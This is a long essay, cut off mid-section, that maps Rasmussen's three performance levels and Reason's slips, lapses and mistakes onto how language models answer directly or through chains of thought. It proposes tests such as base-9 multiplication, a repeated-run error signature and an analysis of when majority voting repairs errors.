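# Rasmussen's skill-, rule- and knowledge-based performance levels applied to language models

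## The three performance levels, Reason's error types, and how a language model produces an answer

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, published the best-known version of the skill-, rule- and knowledge-based framework in 1983, after years of studying people who repaired electronics and ran process plants. The framework sorts human behaviour into three performance levels according to what controls it. An automatic, practised pattern controls skill-based behaviour, a stored rule controls rule-based behaviour, and reasoning from a mental model of the situation controls knowledge-based behaviour. The British psychologist James Reason later linked a type of error to each level, and accident investigators in aviation and medicine still use his terms.

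A language model can also work in ways that resemble Rasmussen's three levels. It can answer at once, follow a procedure that it learned in training or that the user wrote out, or reason in writing before it answers. If the likeness is real, a model's failures should fall into Reason's error types, and each type should look different and need a different remedy. This is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what Rasmussen and Reason meant by their terms, which is often narrower than the words suggest.

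### Rasmussen's three levels

Rasmussen wrote for control room designers. Automation had taken over the normal running of large plants and left operators to handle unforeseen, poorly structured situations, so designers needed to predict what an operator would do in a rare emergency. He doubted that a single quantitative model could do this. He wanted to describe the categories of behaviour qualitatively first, then build more exact models within each category where the evidence allowed.

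In skill-based behaviour, a person forms an intention and then carries out the act as a smooth whole, without conscious control. Typical examples are cycling, handwriting and playing an instrument. Rapid movements end before the senses can correct them, so Rasmussen argued that control must be feedforward, based on an internal model of the body and its surroundings that the senses only keep up to date. Conscious thought can adjust the performance in general terms (be careful, the road is slippery) but does not direct the individual movements. People at this level cannot describe how they control what they do or what information they rely on.

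At the rule-based level, a person in a familiar situation follows a stored rule or procedure that sets the order of a series of skilled routines. The person may have found the rule by experience, learned it from someone else's instructions, or worked it out on an earlier occasion. Often the person never states the goal, because the situation that triggers the rule already implies it. Rasmussen compared how people acquire rules to the survival of the fittest, because a rule persists if it has worked. A rule therefore reflects how the environment has behaved but doesn't explain why. People can usually report the rules they use.

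People work at the knowledge-based level when they face an unfamiliar situation and have no rule for it. They formulate an explicit goal, consider different plans and test them against that goal, either by trial and error or by reasoning with a mental model of how the system works. The label "knowledge" is slightly unfortunate, since anyone who follows a rule well also knows a great deal. Rasmussen meant functional understanding, which lets a person predict what a system will do in a state nobody has seen before. The work is laborious. People can attend to only a few elements at once, so they work through a complex network of causes one simple step at a time and seldom go back to develop a second line of thought alongside the first.

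Rasmussen doubted that verbal reports reveal mental processes, even in knowledge-based work, which one might expect to be the easiest to report because the goal and the model are explicit. He valued the reports because the concepts people use to name their tasks and variables show which category of behaviour they are in.

A single job usually involves all three levels. The line between skill and rule is not sharp, and it shifts with the person's training and attention. A learner driver changes gear by following rules, but after ten years does it without noticing. A level therefore describes how a particular person does a task at a particular moment, so the tasks themselves can't be sorted into "skill tasks" and "rule tasks".

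### Signals, signs and symbols

Rasmussen matched each level with a different way of taking in information. A signal is a continuous quantity in space and time that guides movement directly and has no further meaning. A sign refers to a situation or an action by convention or past experience, and it triggers or modifies a stored pattern of behaviour. A symbol refers to a concept tied to how the system functions, so a person can reason with it. People can use signs to select among existing rules, but not to derive a new rule or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

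Rasmussen's example was a flowmeter, a dial that shows how much fluid is passing through a pipe with a valve in it. When an operator holds the flow at a set point by continuously tracking the needle and correcting any deviation, the reading is a signal. When the operator uses the reading to choose a stock response, it is a sign. If the valve is open, one needle position means that all is well and another means "adjust the flow". If the valve is closed and the needle is not at its proper position, the rule is to recalibrate the meter. If the needle is still in the wrong place after recalibration, no stock response remains, and the operator has to work out what could make fluid move through a pipe with a closed valve, such as a leak. The reading is then a symbol. Whether the same dial gives a signal, a sign or a symbol depends on the context, particularly on what the observer intends and expects.

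Moving from signs to symbols is hard. Rasmussen's evidence came from the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. Coolant was escaping through a stuck-open valve while an instrument in the control room showed a high water level. One operator, Frederick, told Congress he had thought the high level meant there was too much water in the system. He was interpreting the gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. In other accidents, he said, the readings could mislead operators because hardly any of the instruments directly measured what was happening.

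His colleague Faust said the crew were next "trying to gain the proper procedure to go at it." They were still working out which of several procedures applied, but nobody had written one for what was happening. By Faust's account, the operators were still looking for a rule, and each time one didn't fit they tried another, when the situation called for a different kind of thinking.

### Reason's generic error-modelling system

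Rasmussen cared about failures like this one because when people have adapted well to a task, their behavior mostly reflects its demands. Their successes therefore tell us little about how their minds work, and we have to learn that from their limits and errors. He applied the same argument to the artificial intelligence of his day, holding that a program that solved problems as people do would not count as a theory of human thought unless it also broke down as people do.

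Reason began by studying errors. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's memoir, traces this interest to an incident in the early 1970s. Reason was making tea when his cat began to howl for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. Both routines were highly automatic, the kitchen was familiar, and the cat had captured his attention just as he had to put something into a container. The mistake was absurd but not random, and Reason spent much of the following decade on errors of this kind. He later adopted Rasmussen's levels to bring them together with failures of planning and judgment. In 1990 he published the result, the generic error-modelling system (GEMS), which describes how control passes from one level to the next.

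A person starts at the skill-based level, carrying out practised sequences automatically and making occasional attentional checks on progress. Johnson's teaching notes on the system, *GEMS*, divide the check into two questions: are the actions going according to plan, and will the plan still achieve the outcome? If both answers are yes, the routine continues. A missed check often leads to a slip or lapse, typically at a point where the usual routine and the intended one diverge. A badly timed check can also cause errors. Someone who stops after an interruption to work out where they were may overestimate their progress and skip a step, or underestimate it and repeat one.

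When a check turns up a problem, the person moves to the rule-based level. They look for a familiar pattern in the immediate situation that matches a stored rule of the form "if the situation is this, do that". If a rule fits, they apply it and see whether the problem goes away. If the problem remains, they usually look for another rule.

The person turns to the knowledge-based level only when that search fails. They then reason from a mental model, often by analogy with a better-understood problem. Once they have a plan, they carry it out using practised routines and resume the checking.

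The order matters because people are reluctant to take the last step. Johnson summarises Reason's view as being that people will use even a wrong rule before they accept the effort of working at the knowledge-based level. Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, from his later book *The Human Contribution*, calls people "furious pattern matchers" and lists "reluctant rationality" among the biases behind mistakes. The Three Mile Island crew are a good example of this behaviour.

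In GEMS, slips and lapses happen before the person has noticed a problem, while mistakes happen afterwards, when the person knows that something needs solving but solves it wrongly.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Reason defined an error as any occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. In two of Reason's examples that Darby repeats, a pedestrian struck down by falling space debris has not made an error, and a golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green has not played correctly.

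A slip is an action that departs from the plan because it is carried out incorrectly. Reason's 1990 definition, reproduced in the course material *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, counts a failure of execution or storage as a slip or lapse whether or not the plan was adequate. Many summaries also require the plan to be sound, as it is in the textbook case. Under Reason's definition, a person can choose the wrong plan and then carry it out incorrectly, and an analyst should record two errors.

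Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips, the largest group, are strong habit intrusions. The person's attention is elsewhere at a choice point, and a well-practised sequence of actions replaces the intended one. In 1982, for example, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker. The top deck sheared off and six people died. Reason calls such errors strong-but-wrong, meaning that the action follows frequent past practice when the present case calls for something else.

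A lapse is a failure of memory during execution. A person walks to the fridge and forgets why, or comes home to find the letter still on the hall table. Lapses often show up as omitted steps, but not all omitted steps are lapses. Reason's chapter suggests that a step can go missing because the planner never saw the need for it, because the intention faded from memory, because it dropped out during execution, or because the person checking didn't notice its absence. An observer who sees only the omission cannot tell which of these happened. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) nonetheless explicitly equates lapses with errors of omission.

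Mistakes are planning failures in which the actions go as intended but the plan cannot achieve the goal. Rule-based mistakes take three forms. A person can apply a good rule where it does not fit, as when a family doctor in a flu epidemic sends a feverish child home and misses meningitis. A person can apply a bad rule, as when a technician rewiring a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. A person can also fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard operating procedure.

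A knowledge-based mistake is a faulty plan that someone makes in an unfamiliar situation because their model of it is incomplete or wrong. These mistakes vary widely because they aren't distortions of a standard routine, but some patterns recur. People jump between parts of the problem without settling on any, or focus on one small detail and neglect the larger problem. They also favour evidence that confirms their first idea.

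Reason thought that one tendency, which he named under-specification, underlies all of these error types. When attention, memory or knowledge leaves part of a task undetermined, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the general context, which usually works. Because this tendency occurs at all three levels, a wrong answer cannot be classed as a slip just because it is a common answer.

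Reason's medical examples put the types side by side:

- A physician writes 5 milligrams on a prescription in place of 0.5. This is a slip.
- A nurse gives a dose late. This is a lapse.
- A physician adjusts the dose of an aminoglycoside, an antibiotic, for a patient with kidney problems, and uses the wrong formula. This is a rule-based mistake.
- A junior doctor makes no adjustment at all, unaware that kidney disease calls for one. This is a knowledge-based mistake.

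The patient in three of these cases might receive the same wrong dose. The cases differ in how the dose came about, which the chart does not record. The last example can also look like the third form of rule-based mistake, because a rule for adjusting the dose exists and the junior doctor did not apply it. Reason classifies it as knowledge-based because this doctor did not know the rule. Anyone who applies the classification therefore needs evidence about what was in the person's head.

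None of the four is a violation, which is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe procedure. A doctor who knew that the dose needed adjusting but skipped the calculation to save time would have committed a violation. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, attributes errors to problems in handling information and violations to problems of motivation. People may break a rule to cut corners, to seek a thrill, or because they cannot otherwise get the work done. A single accident can involve both errors and violations. At Chernobyl in 1986, a slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then chose to continue their test in breach of safe operating procedures, partly because they did not understand the physics of the reactor.

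According to the same 1995 article, different error types have different mechanisms and require different methods of managing risk, which is the practical reason for sorting them. A clearer prescription form may prevent the first dosing error, but it won't help the junior doctor, who needs to learn about kidneys. Some researchers doubt that the three levels hold up as a theory of people, but the link between error type and remedy is the part that would be useful for machines.

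### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The software splits the user's text into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms the result. The settings that govern these operations, called weights, stay fixed while the model is in use.

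The network's final layer produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens *j*. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Each run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass and yields one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating the process until it picks a token that marks the end.

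A direct answer is one that the model gives with no written reasoning before it. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 immediately answers "408" or gives a wrong number. An answer of fifty tokens still takes fifty passes through the network, and the later passes can use the earlier tokens. But the first token constrains much of the rest of the answer, and the model produces it using only the computation inside the network.

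That computation has a fixed depth. In the standard design, information only moves up through the layers within a pass, so a network with 80 layers has 80 sequential steps to compute the next token, however hard the question. Later positions can use the internal results of earlier ones, but only those from lower layers. The top layer's output can reach the bottom layer only through the token that the software has just chosen.

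A chain of thought uses that route. The model writes out its reasoning before its answer and can read it back as it continues. For 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input for later passes, so the model no longer has to complete the whole multiplication in one pass through the layers. The written text adds sequential steps and serves as working memory. However, the extra tokens take more time and money, and a wrong intermediate result stays in the input, where later passes can build on it.

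Early users got models to write a chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to go step by step. A reasoning model is trained to write one without being asked. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. Leading models now generally work this way, and many let the user set the amount of reasoning or turn it off. Some developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

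Developers first adjust the network's weights so that it assigns high probability to the actual next token across an enormous body of text, and then train it further on examples of good responses to instructions. For the reasoning stage that follows, they commonly use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own attempts instead of on examples to copy. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a piece of code that must pass tests. Each attempt includes a chain of thought and a final answer. In one common scheme, a correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. The program then changes the weights to make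 the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the incorrect attempts less probable.

Over many problems, this favours the kinds of writing that tend to come before correct answers, such as rechecking a sum or abandoning a stalled approach, without anyone having to supply the reasoning. But a score that depends only on the final answer does not test whether the written steps describe the computation that produced that answer. Rasmussen had the same doubt about what his operators told him, and using a chain of thought as evidence of how a model reached its answer requires at least as much care.

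## Stating the correspondence so that evidence can count against it

The simplest version of the correspondence assigns each level by the form of the answer. A direct answer counts as skill-based, a learned procedure as rule-based, and a chain of thought as knowledge-based.

This version is easy to remember, but it is almost impossible to refute because it assigns levels by the form of the answer. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong twice, first without working and then with it. An analyst would record a slip and then a knowledge-based mistake, even though both errors may have had the same cause. The labels only describe whether each answer included working. A useful mapping needs another way to assign levels and predictions that could turn out false.

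### One multiplication under four criteria

Four of the ways Rasmussen described his levels could serve as criteria for telling them apart: how familiar the task is, what controls the behaviour, how the person uses information, and whether the person can report what they did. In a control room, the four criteria usually indicate the same level. An operator facing an unknown fault has no rule, sets an explicit goal, reads the dials as symbols and can usually tell a colleague what they are trying to do. With a language model, the criteria indicate different levels, even for a simple calculation like 17 × 24. Suppose the model writes out the usual working, 340 + 68 = 408.

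Judged by familiarity, this two-digit multiplication is skill-based. Such problems must be among the most common exercises in the training text, and this particular product probably occurs there many times.

Classifying the response by type of control gives a different answer. The model split 24 into 20 and 4, multiplied each part, and added the results, although the question did not ask for the steps in that order. The order seems to come from a stored procedure, which makes the response rule-based. The response also contains no explicit goal, which is typical of rule-based behaviour.

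The use of information is harder to classify. The multiplication sign is a sign in Rasmussen's sense, since it calls up a routine. But the model also adds 340 to 68, and Rasmussen thought that only symbols could be formally processed in this way. Read strictly, this makes the addition knowledge-based, which seems absurd for a sum that a ten-year-old can do. Rasmussen may well have meant concepts tied to how a system functions, and the model may be manipulating digits without understanding what multiplication does. The written working can't show whether it understands, because a model that understood place value and a model that had memorised the layout would write the same lines.

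Judged by ability to report, different parts of the response fall at different levels. The model wrote out its procedure in full, so the sum as a whole looks rule-based. But it produced the 68 in one step without showing how, so that step looks skill-based. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much, because it can recite the schoolbook method whether or not the network used anything like it.

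So the same correct response counts as skill-, rule- or knowledge-based, depending on the criterion. Type of control is the best criterion to keep, because Rasmussen defined the levels by what controls behaviour, and the other three criteria are closer to symptoms. Familiarity is still useful for choosing test problems, since an experimenter can vary it deliberately.

A single answer does not show which level of control produced it, so an experimenter has to change the problem and see what stays the same. One such change is to ask for 17 × 24 in base 9, where the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. "17" now means sixteen and "24" means twenty-two. Their product is 352 in ordinary numbers, which base 9 writes as 431 (four eighty-ones, three nines and a one). A model under the control of the everyday procedure will write 408, as it would in base 10, and since 408 is also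 a legitimate base-9 number, the mistake is not obvious from the digits. A model that works from what the digits mean should get 431, or at least make a different mistake. Even 431 does not prove knowledge-based work, because converting to base 10, multiplying and converting back is also a textbook procedure.

### The nesting problem

A 500-token chain of thought takes 500 forward passes, and the network produces each token exactly as it produces the first token of a direct answer. If direct answers are skill-based, then so is every token of the chain of thought, even though the correspondence classes that reasoning as knowledge-based.

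The levels are nested in human performance too, so nesting does not invalidate the comparison. Rasmussen warned in the caption to his best-known diagram that the levels are not alternatives and that they interact in ways the diagram barely captures. An engineer who reasons from first principles to locate a leak still relies on practised skill to read the dials and write notes. *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) points out that operators often have to perceive, judge and act all at once, so an analyst normally has to consider all three levels together. Nesting does rule out the simple version of the comparison, which assigns a whole response to one level according to its format.

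For Rasmussen and Reason, however, a person who moves up to the knowledge-based level starts using a second mechanism, which is slow, conscious reasoning with a mental model. A language model has no second mechanism, since the same network writes both careful reasoning and quick answers. If a chain of thought does knowledge-based work, whatever makes it so must be in the text, specifically in the goal and problem description that the model has written down and that later passes read.

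The mapping can survive as a claim about stretches of work within a response:

- A stretch is skill-based if the model produces it in one go, with no written steps behind it, like the 68 above.
- It is rule-based if a procedure sets the order of the steps and the model called that procedure up by recognising a type of problem. If someone changes a detail so that the procedure no longer fits, the model should tend to carry on with the same steps.
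- It is knowledge-based if no stored procedure fits and the written goal and description govern what comes next. If someone edits the description, the later steps should change to match.

In this version, a chain of thought allows a model to do knowledge-based work but does not guarantee it. A direct answer rules out written knowledge-based work, though the model may still run a procedure inside its layers. The drawback is that the analyst now has to divide each response into stretches, and two analysts may well divide it differently.

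### Three levels or two

Psychologists more often divide thinking in two. The best-known account, Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), contrasts quick, automatic judgement with slow, effortful reasoning. Direct answers and chains of thought fit that division much more easily than they fit Rasmussen's three levels, so a third level is justified only if it explains something about language models that two levels don't.

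The argument for using Rasmussen's levels rests on the middle one, rule-based performance. A model can write two thousand careful-looking tokens while following a procedure that does not suit the problem. This is slow thinking if judged by speed, but close to automatic if judged by how the behaviour is controlled. Someone who thinks in terms of fast and slow will want to give the model more time, but if the model is misapplying a procedure, the extra tokens will mostly carry out the same wrong steps at greater length. It would be better to change what the model recognises, or to tell it that the usual method does not apply.

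If the same remedies work for misapplied procedures as for every other error in a chain of thought, the rule-based level adds nothing, and the two-way split is preferable because it is simpler.

### Earlier uses of the levels for machines

Engineers applied the levels to machines before reasoning models existed. Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, related the three levels to expertise and uncertainty to help designers decide which tasks to give to an autonomous system and which to leave to people.

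Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, used the levels to argue that machine learning could handle only the lower ones. In the paper's driving examples, keeping a car between two painted lines is skill-based, and stopping at a stop sign is rule-based. Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves is knowledge-based, because the driver has to infer the rest of it. Cummings adds a fourth level, expertise, above knowledge for cases such as a junction with several conflicting signs, where a driver has to rely on judgement.

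The argument depends on a distinction between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, and top-down reasoning, which fills gaps from experience and expectation. Cummings held that machine learning lacked top-down reasoning altogether. In one of the cases, a driverless shuttle was in a crash with a lorry that was backing up slowly. The lorry driver expected the vehicle behind to give way, as a human driver would. The shuttle had no rule for this, but it also could not reverse, so better reasoning might not have prevented the crash.

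Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers that fail when snow covers a lane marking or when someone puts a few stickers on a sign. It supports a claim about computer vision better than one about machine learning in general, and language models that reason in writing have since given grounds to doubt the general claim. Cummings puts expert judgement at the fourth and highest level, where uncertainty is greatest, yet describes it as quick and intuitive. If this is right, speed does not reliably indicate the level of performance, even in people.

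van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, applied the levels to the automation itself. An autopilot that continuously corrects an aircraft's path is skill-based on their account. Their example of rule-based automation is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system that pushed the nose down when it detected a stall. In its original form MCAS acted when three conditions held: the sensor for the wing's angle to the airflow gave a high reading, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated the action for as long as the conditions remained true.

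In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, that sensor gave a false high reading. Van Paassen and colleagues imagined a person watching the same signal, which indicated a stall from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Someone who knew how aircraft fly and what MCAS was for would have concluded that the sensor had failed. This inference is the missing knowledge-based step. Van Paassen and colleagues thought no current automation could make it, and concluded that designers need consider only the skill and rule levels.

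They then sorted automation failures into four classes. Basic failures, such as a broken sensor, are comparable to skill-based errors. Design-induced failures, where the automation does what its designers specified in a situation they did not foresee, are comparable to rule-based errors. Coordination failures and systemic failures concern how automation interacts with operators and other automation, so they have no counterpart among Reason's error types.

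Little of this carries over directly to language models. Nothing in a language model wears out as a sensor does. A design-induced failure traces back to a condition that an engineer wrote down and can correct, but nobody wrote the procedures that a language model learns in training. Neither Cummings nor van Paassen and colleagues pair the levels with direct answers, learned procedures and chains of thought, so their work can't show whether that pairing holds.

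### Predictions from Reason's table

Rasmussen preferred errors to successes as evidence, and this mapping also has to be tested on errors, because a correct answer doesn't show which level produced it. In the multiplication example, a model could reach 408 by recall, by procedure or by understanding place value, and the answer would look the same each time. An impressive record on hard problems is no more informative.

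Reason supplied the raw material. Reason (1990), in *Human Error*, compared the error types on eight dimensions, which reduce to the following:

| Dimension | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Routine action | Problem-solving | Problem-solving |
| Attention | On something else | On the problem | On the problem |
| Control | Mainly automatic | Mainly automatic | Limited and conscious |
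| Form of the error | Largely predictable | Largely predictable | Variable |
| Errors per opportunity | Few | Few | Many |
| Main influence | Frequency of past use | Frequency of past use | Outside circumstances |
| Detection | Usually quick | Difficult, often needs outside help | Difficult, often needs outside help |
| A change in the situation | Person knows of it but does not recall it in time | Person expects it but not when or how | Person does not anticipate it |

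Three of these rows are no use for a language model. The activity row restates the classification. The attention row assumes a mind that can wander, which a model doesn't have (the operation called attention is a different thing). The third row depends on the word "conscious", which nobody knows how to apply to a model.

The rest do give predictions. If a failure is a slip or a rule-based mistake, someone who knows what is common in the training text should be able to write down the likely wrong answer before running the model. For knowledge-based mistakes, that guess should usually be wrong. More training on a familiar pattern should produce more of the slips and rule-based mistakes that follow the pattern, while knowledge-based mistakes should depend more on how the prompt presents the problem. A model that rereads its own work should catch many of its slips but miss most of its mistakes.

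The row about change is harder to apply to language models. Suppose the model writes that it is working in base 9, lays out a sound plan, and then carries at ten out of habit. The relevant fact was in its output, but the model did not use it at the right moment, which is Reason's description of a slip. A rule-based mistake would be closer to a model that can handle other bases but misses the cue because the prompt mentions base 9 only in passing. A knowledge-based mistake would require something the training had not prepared the model for, such as an invented number system whose columns are worth 1, 7 and 30.

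Only that last row separates all three types. In every other row, rule-based mistakes share an entry with either slips or knowledge-based mistakes. They are predictable, like slips, and hard to detect, like knowledge-based mistakes. They are therefore the only type in which an outsider can predict the wrong answer and the model still does not detect it on rereading. A simple division into fast and slow gives no reason to expect that combination, so it is the best place to look for evidence that the third level is worth having.

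### What the human error shares can predict

SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), a page in an aviation safety reference, puts 61 per cent of human errors at the skill-based level, 27 per cent at the rule-based level and 11 per cent at the knowledge-based level. Looking for the same proportions in a language model would be a mistake, partly because nobody should rely heavily on the figures.

SKYbrary gives no source for its figures. The closest candidates are two small laboratory experiments that Alexander describes. In 1984 Allwood asked sixteen people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Of their errors, 62 per cent were in execution, 21 per cent in the choice of solution method and 5 per cent in higher-level mathematics. Most of the rest were skipped steps. In 1987 Rizzo and colleagues recorded 1,277 errors by sixteen people using a database, and slips were again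 the largest group. SKYbrary's figures may come from averaging studies like these, but that is a guess. Neither experiment sampled human work in general.

The share of each error type also depends on who records the errors. Alexander's own analysis of aviation incident reports found relatively few slips and many lapses and mistakes. Pilots seem to have caught most of their slips before they led to anything worth reporting.

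A deeper problem is that a share of errors ignores how often each kind could have occurred. SKYbrary itself notes that the order reverses when errors are counted per opportunity, because people perform far more skill-based tasks than rule-based ones, and far more rule-based than knowledge-based ones. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance*, a study of 99 errors reported by 72 mechanics, likewise suggests that accident data contain many skill-based errors because workplaces offer many opportunities for them, not necessarily because skilled behaviour is unreliable.

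Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job involves 10,000 routine actions, 500 decisions about which rule to apply and 50 problems that no rule covers, and that the worker makes 61, 27 and 11 errors on them respectively. The error rates are then 0.6 per cent, 5.4 per cent and 22 per cent, so the level with the fewest errors has the highest error rate.

If the correspondence holds, language models should make the fewest errors per opportunity in skill-based stretches and the most in knowledge-based ones. Raw error counts will mostly reflect the mix of tasks in the test. A benchmark full of novel puzzles, for example, will produce many more knowledge-based mistakes than a day of routine data entry.

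But error rates cannot show where one level stops and the next begins. He and Söffker took tasks and human error probabilities from three databases, used mainly for nuclear power plants, and sorted the tasks by level. The probabilities formed a continuum from skill to rule to knowledge, so an analyst who sees a model fail on 3 per cent of steps can't infer the level from that rate.

### A signature for repeated runs

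Reason's contrast between predictable and variable errors suggests a test for language models. A model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of its earlier attempts, and the pattern of its answers might show what kind of error it is making. Nobody can run this test on a person, because a person would remember the earlier attempts.

The signature that follows is an inference from Reason's table, and neither Reason nor Rasmussen proposed it. The model has to sample tokens at random, or its runs will be nearly identical. Let *p* be the proportion of runs that reach the right answer, and *c* the proportion of wrong runs that give the most common wrong answer.

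- If the model is making slips, *p* should be high. The model can do the task, and an occasional run goes astray.
- If it is making a rule-based mistake, *p* should be low and *c* high, because run after run applies the same unsuitable procedure.
- If it is making knowledge-based mistakes, *p* and *c* should both be low, because each run improvises and goes wrong in its own way.

In twenty runs of the base-9 problem, eighteen answers of 431, one of 421 and one of 531 would suggest slips (*p* is 0.9). Seventeen answers of 408 and three of 431 would suggest that the model was multiplying in base 10 (*p* is 0.15 and *c* is 1). If four runs gave 431 and no wrong answer appeared more than three times in the other sixteen, *p* would be 0.2 and *c* at most 0.19, which is the knowledge-based pattern. *c* means little when only a few runs are wrong, because with two wrong runs it can only be 0.5 or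 1.

Original MCAS behaved very much like the second pattern. While its conditions held, it issued the same wrong command again and again.

There is good reason to doubt that language models' errors will divide so neatly, because slips can repeat. In an example from *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a questioner leads someone through a series of answers (oak, croak, joke, cloak, smoke) and then asks what they call the white of an egg. The great majority reply "yolk", even though they know better. A prompt that sets up a strong habit could likewise make a model repeat a slip on most runs, and the slip would look like a rule-based mistake.

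The prediction that knowledge-based mistakes will scatter is the most likely of the three to fail. These mistakes might cluster too, because under-specification, which Reason saw behind all the error types, would pull them towards familiar answers. A hundred runs of one model also have the same weights, and so the same gaps. Even if the mistakes do scatter, the cause could be something other than improvisation. For instance, the model could have several stored procedures and use a different one each time.

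Changing the problem helps with some of this. If the model is multiplying in base 10, it should answer 325 when asked for 25 × 13 in base 9, where the right answer is 336. An experimenter can record that prediction before running the test. Identical wrong answers on one problem are weak evidence for a rule, but the evidence is much stronger if a stated procedure correctly predicts the wrong answers on twenty new problems. The chain of thought may help to identify habit slips, because it can show that the model named base 9 and wrote down a sound plan before lapsing into base 10.

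### What a vote can repair

The signature is useful because it predicts which errors can be corrected simply by running the model several times and taking the majority answer.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step will fail a 100-step task more often than it succeeds, if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result. Its chance of getting through all 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

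Now have three copies of the model do each step, and pass on whichever answer at least two of them give. If each copy errs with probability *q*, the chance that two or more err is

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

With *q* at 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises to about 97 per cent. The calculation also counts as failures the cases in which two copies err in different ways and no majority forms. The vote takes three times as much computation and removes nearly all of the failures. Experiments with voting on long tasks provide evidence on whether real slips are independent enough for this to work.

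The same formula shows what happens when the model has a wrong rule. If *q* is 0.5, the vote doesn't change the error rate. If the model misapplies a procedure in 90 per cent of runs and gets the same wrong answer each time, the majority will be wrong in about 97 per cent of cases, because the occasional correct run is usually outvoted. Two or three runs will then agree on the wrong answer, which a user could easily take as a reason to trust it.

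Voting does not correct an error that all the copies share, even if the error is rare. Suppose each step has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a bad rule that all three copies follow. They all give the same wrong answer on that step, the vote passes it on, and the chance of completing 100 steps stays at 37 per cent. Similarly, three copies of the original MCAS logic wired to the same faulty sensor would all have pushed the nose down. Boeing's revised version compares the readings of two sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also blocks a second activation during the same event. Both changes alter when the rule applies, which adding copies of the old rule would not have done.

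Scattered errors fall in between. If a model is right in 30 per cent of runs and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will win a majority of three runs only about 22 per cent of the time, and otherwise there will be no majority. With a hundred runs, the right answer should get about thirty votes and each wrong answer only one, so the most popular answer will almost certainly be correct. The success of voting therefore does not prove that the errors were slips.

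The size of the gain from voting gives some indication of how many errors the copies share. If half of the 1 per cent error rate per step in the 100-step task comes from independent slips and half from a shared wrong rule, the three-way vote removes almost all of the slips and none of the shared errors. The success rate then rises from 37 per cent to about 60 per cent, whereas fully independent errors would allow it to reach 97 per cent. Measuring the smaller gain would be a reason to stop adding votes and look for the shared rule.

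## Testing whether direct answers resemble skill-based performance

The testable form of the mapping classes a stretch of output as skill-based if the model produces it without first writing out any steps. To test the resemblance, researchers can forbid written reasoning and measure what the model can still do. If direct answers resemble human skill, they should succeed on familiar material but fail on new problems. The model should also be unable to describe how it reached its answers, and practice should let it quickly and directly answer problems that once needed written steps.

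### Keeping the working out of the answer

Telling a model to answer immediately doesn't guarantee a direct answer, because the model may still include a line or two of working. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the reasoning setting switched off and put solved examples in the prompt, each with a question and a bare answer. They also started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token had to begin the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave a reasoning model an empty reasoning block, which made it continue as if its reasoning had already ended.

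Researchers still have to read the outputs, because scores alone can make a change in response format look like an inability to do the task. With ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers correctly about 91 per cent of the time. When Baherwani and colleagues put an irrelevant list of animals or fruits before the answer, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the model wrote at length instead of keeping to the short format.

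The test can also underestimate a model. Developers train reasoning models to write before they answer, so a test that removes this step puts them in a condition that was rare in training. A low score may mean that the network can't do the task in one pass, or only that it has had little training in doing so.

### The limit on one pass

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ when it answers immediately. Circuits for these problems have a fixed number of layers, though the layers can get wider as the input grows and do more operations in parallel. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, TC⁰ excludes many problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one, such as deciding whether one-way roads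 lead from one town to another.

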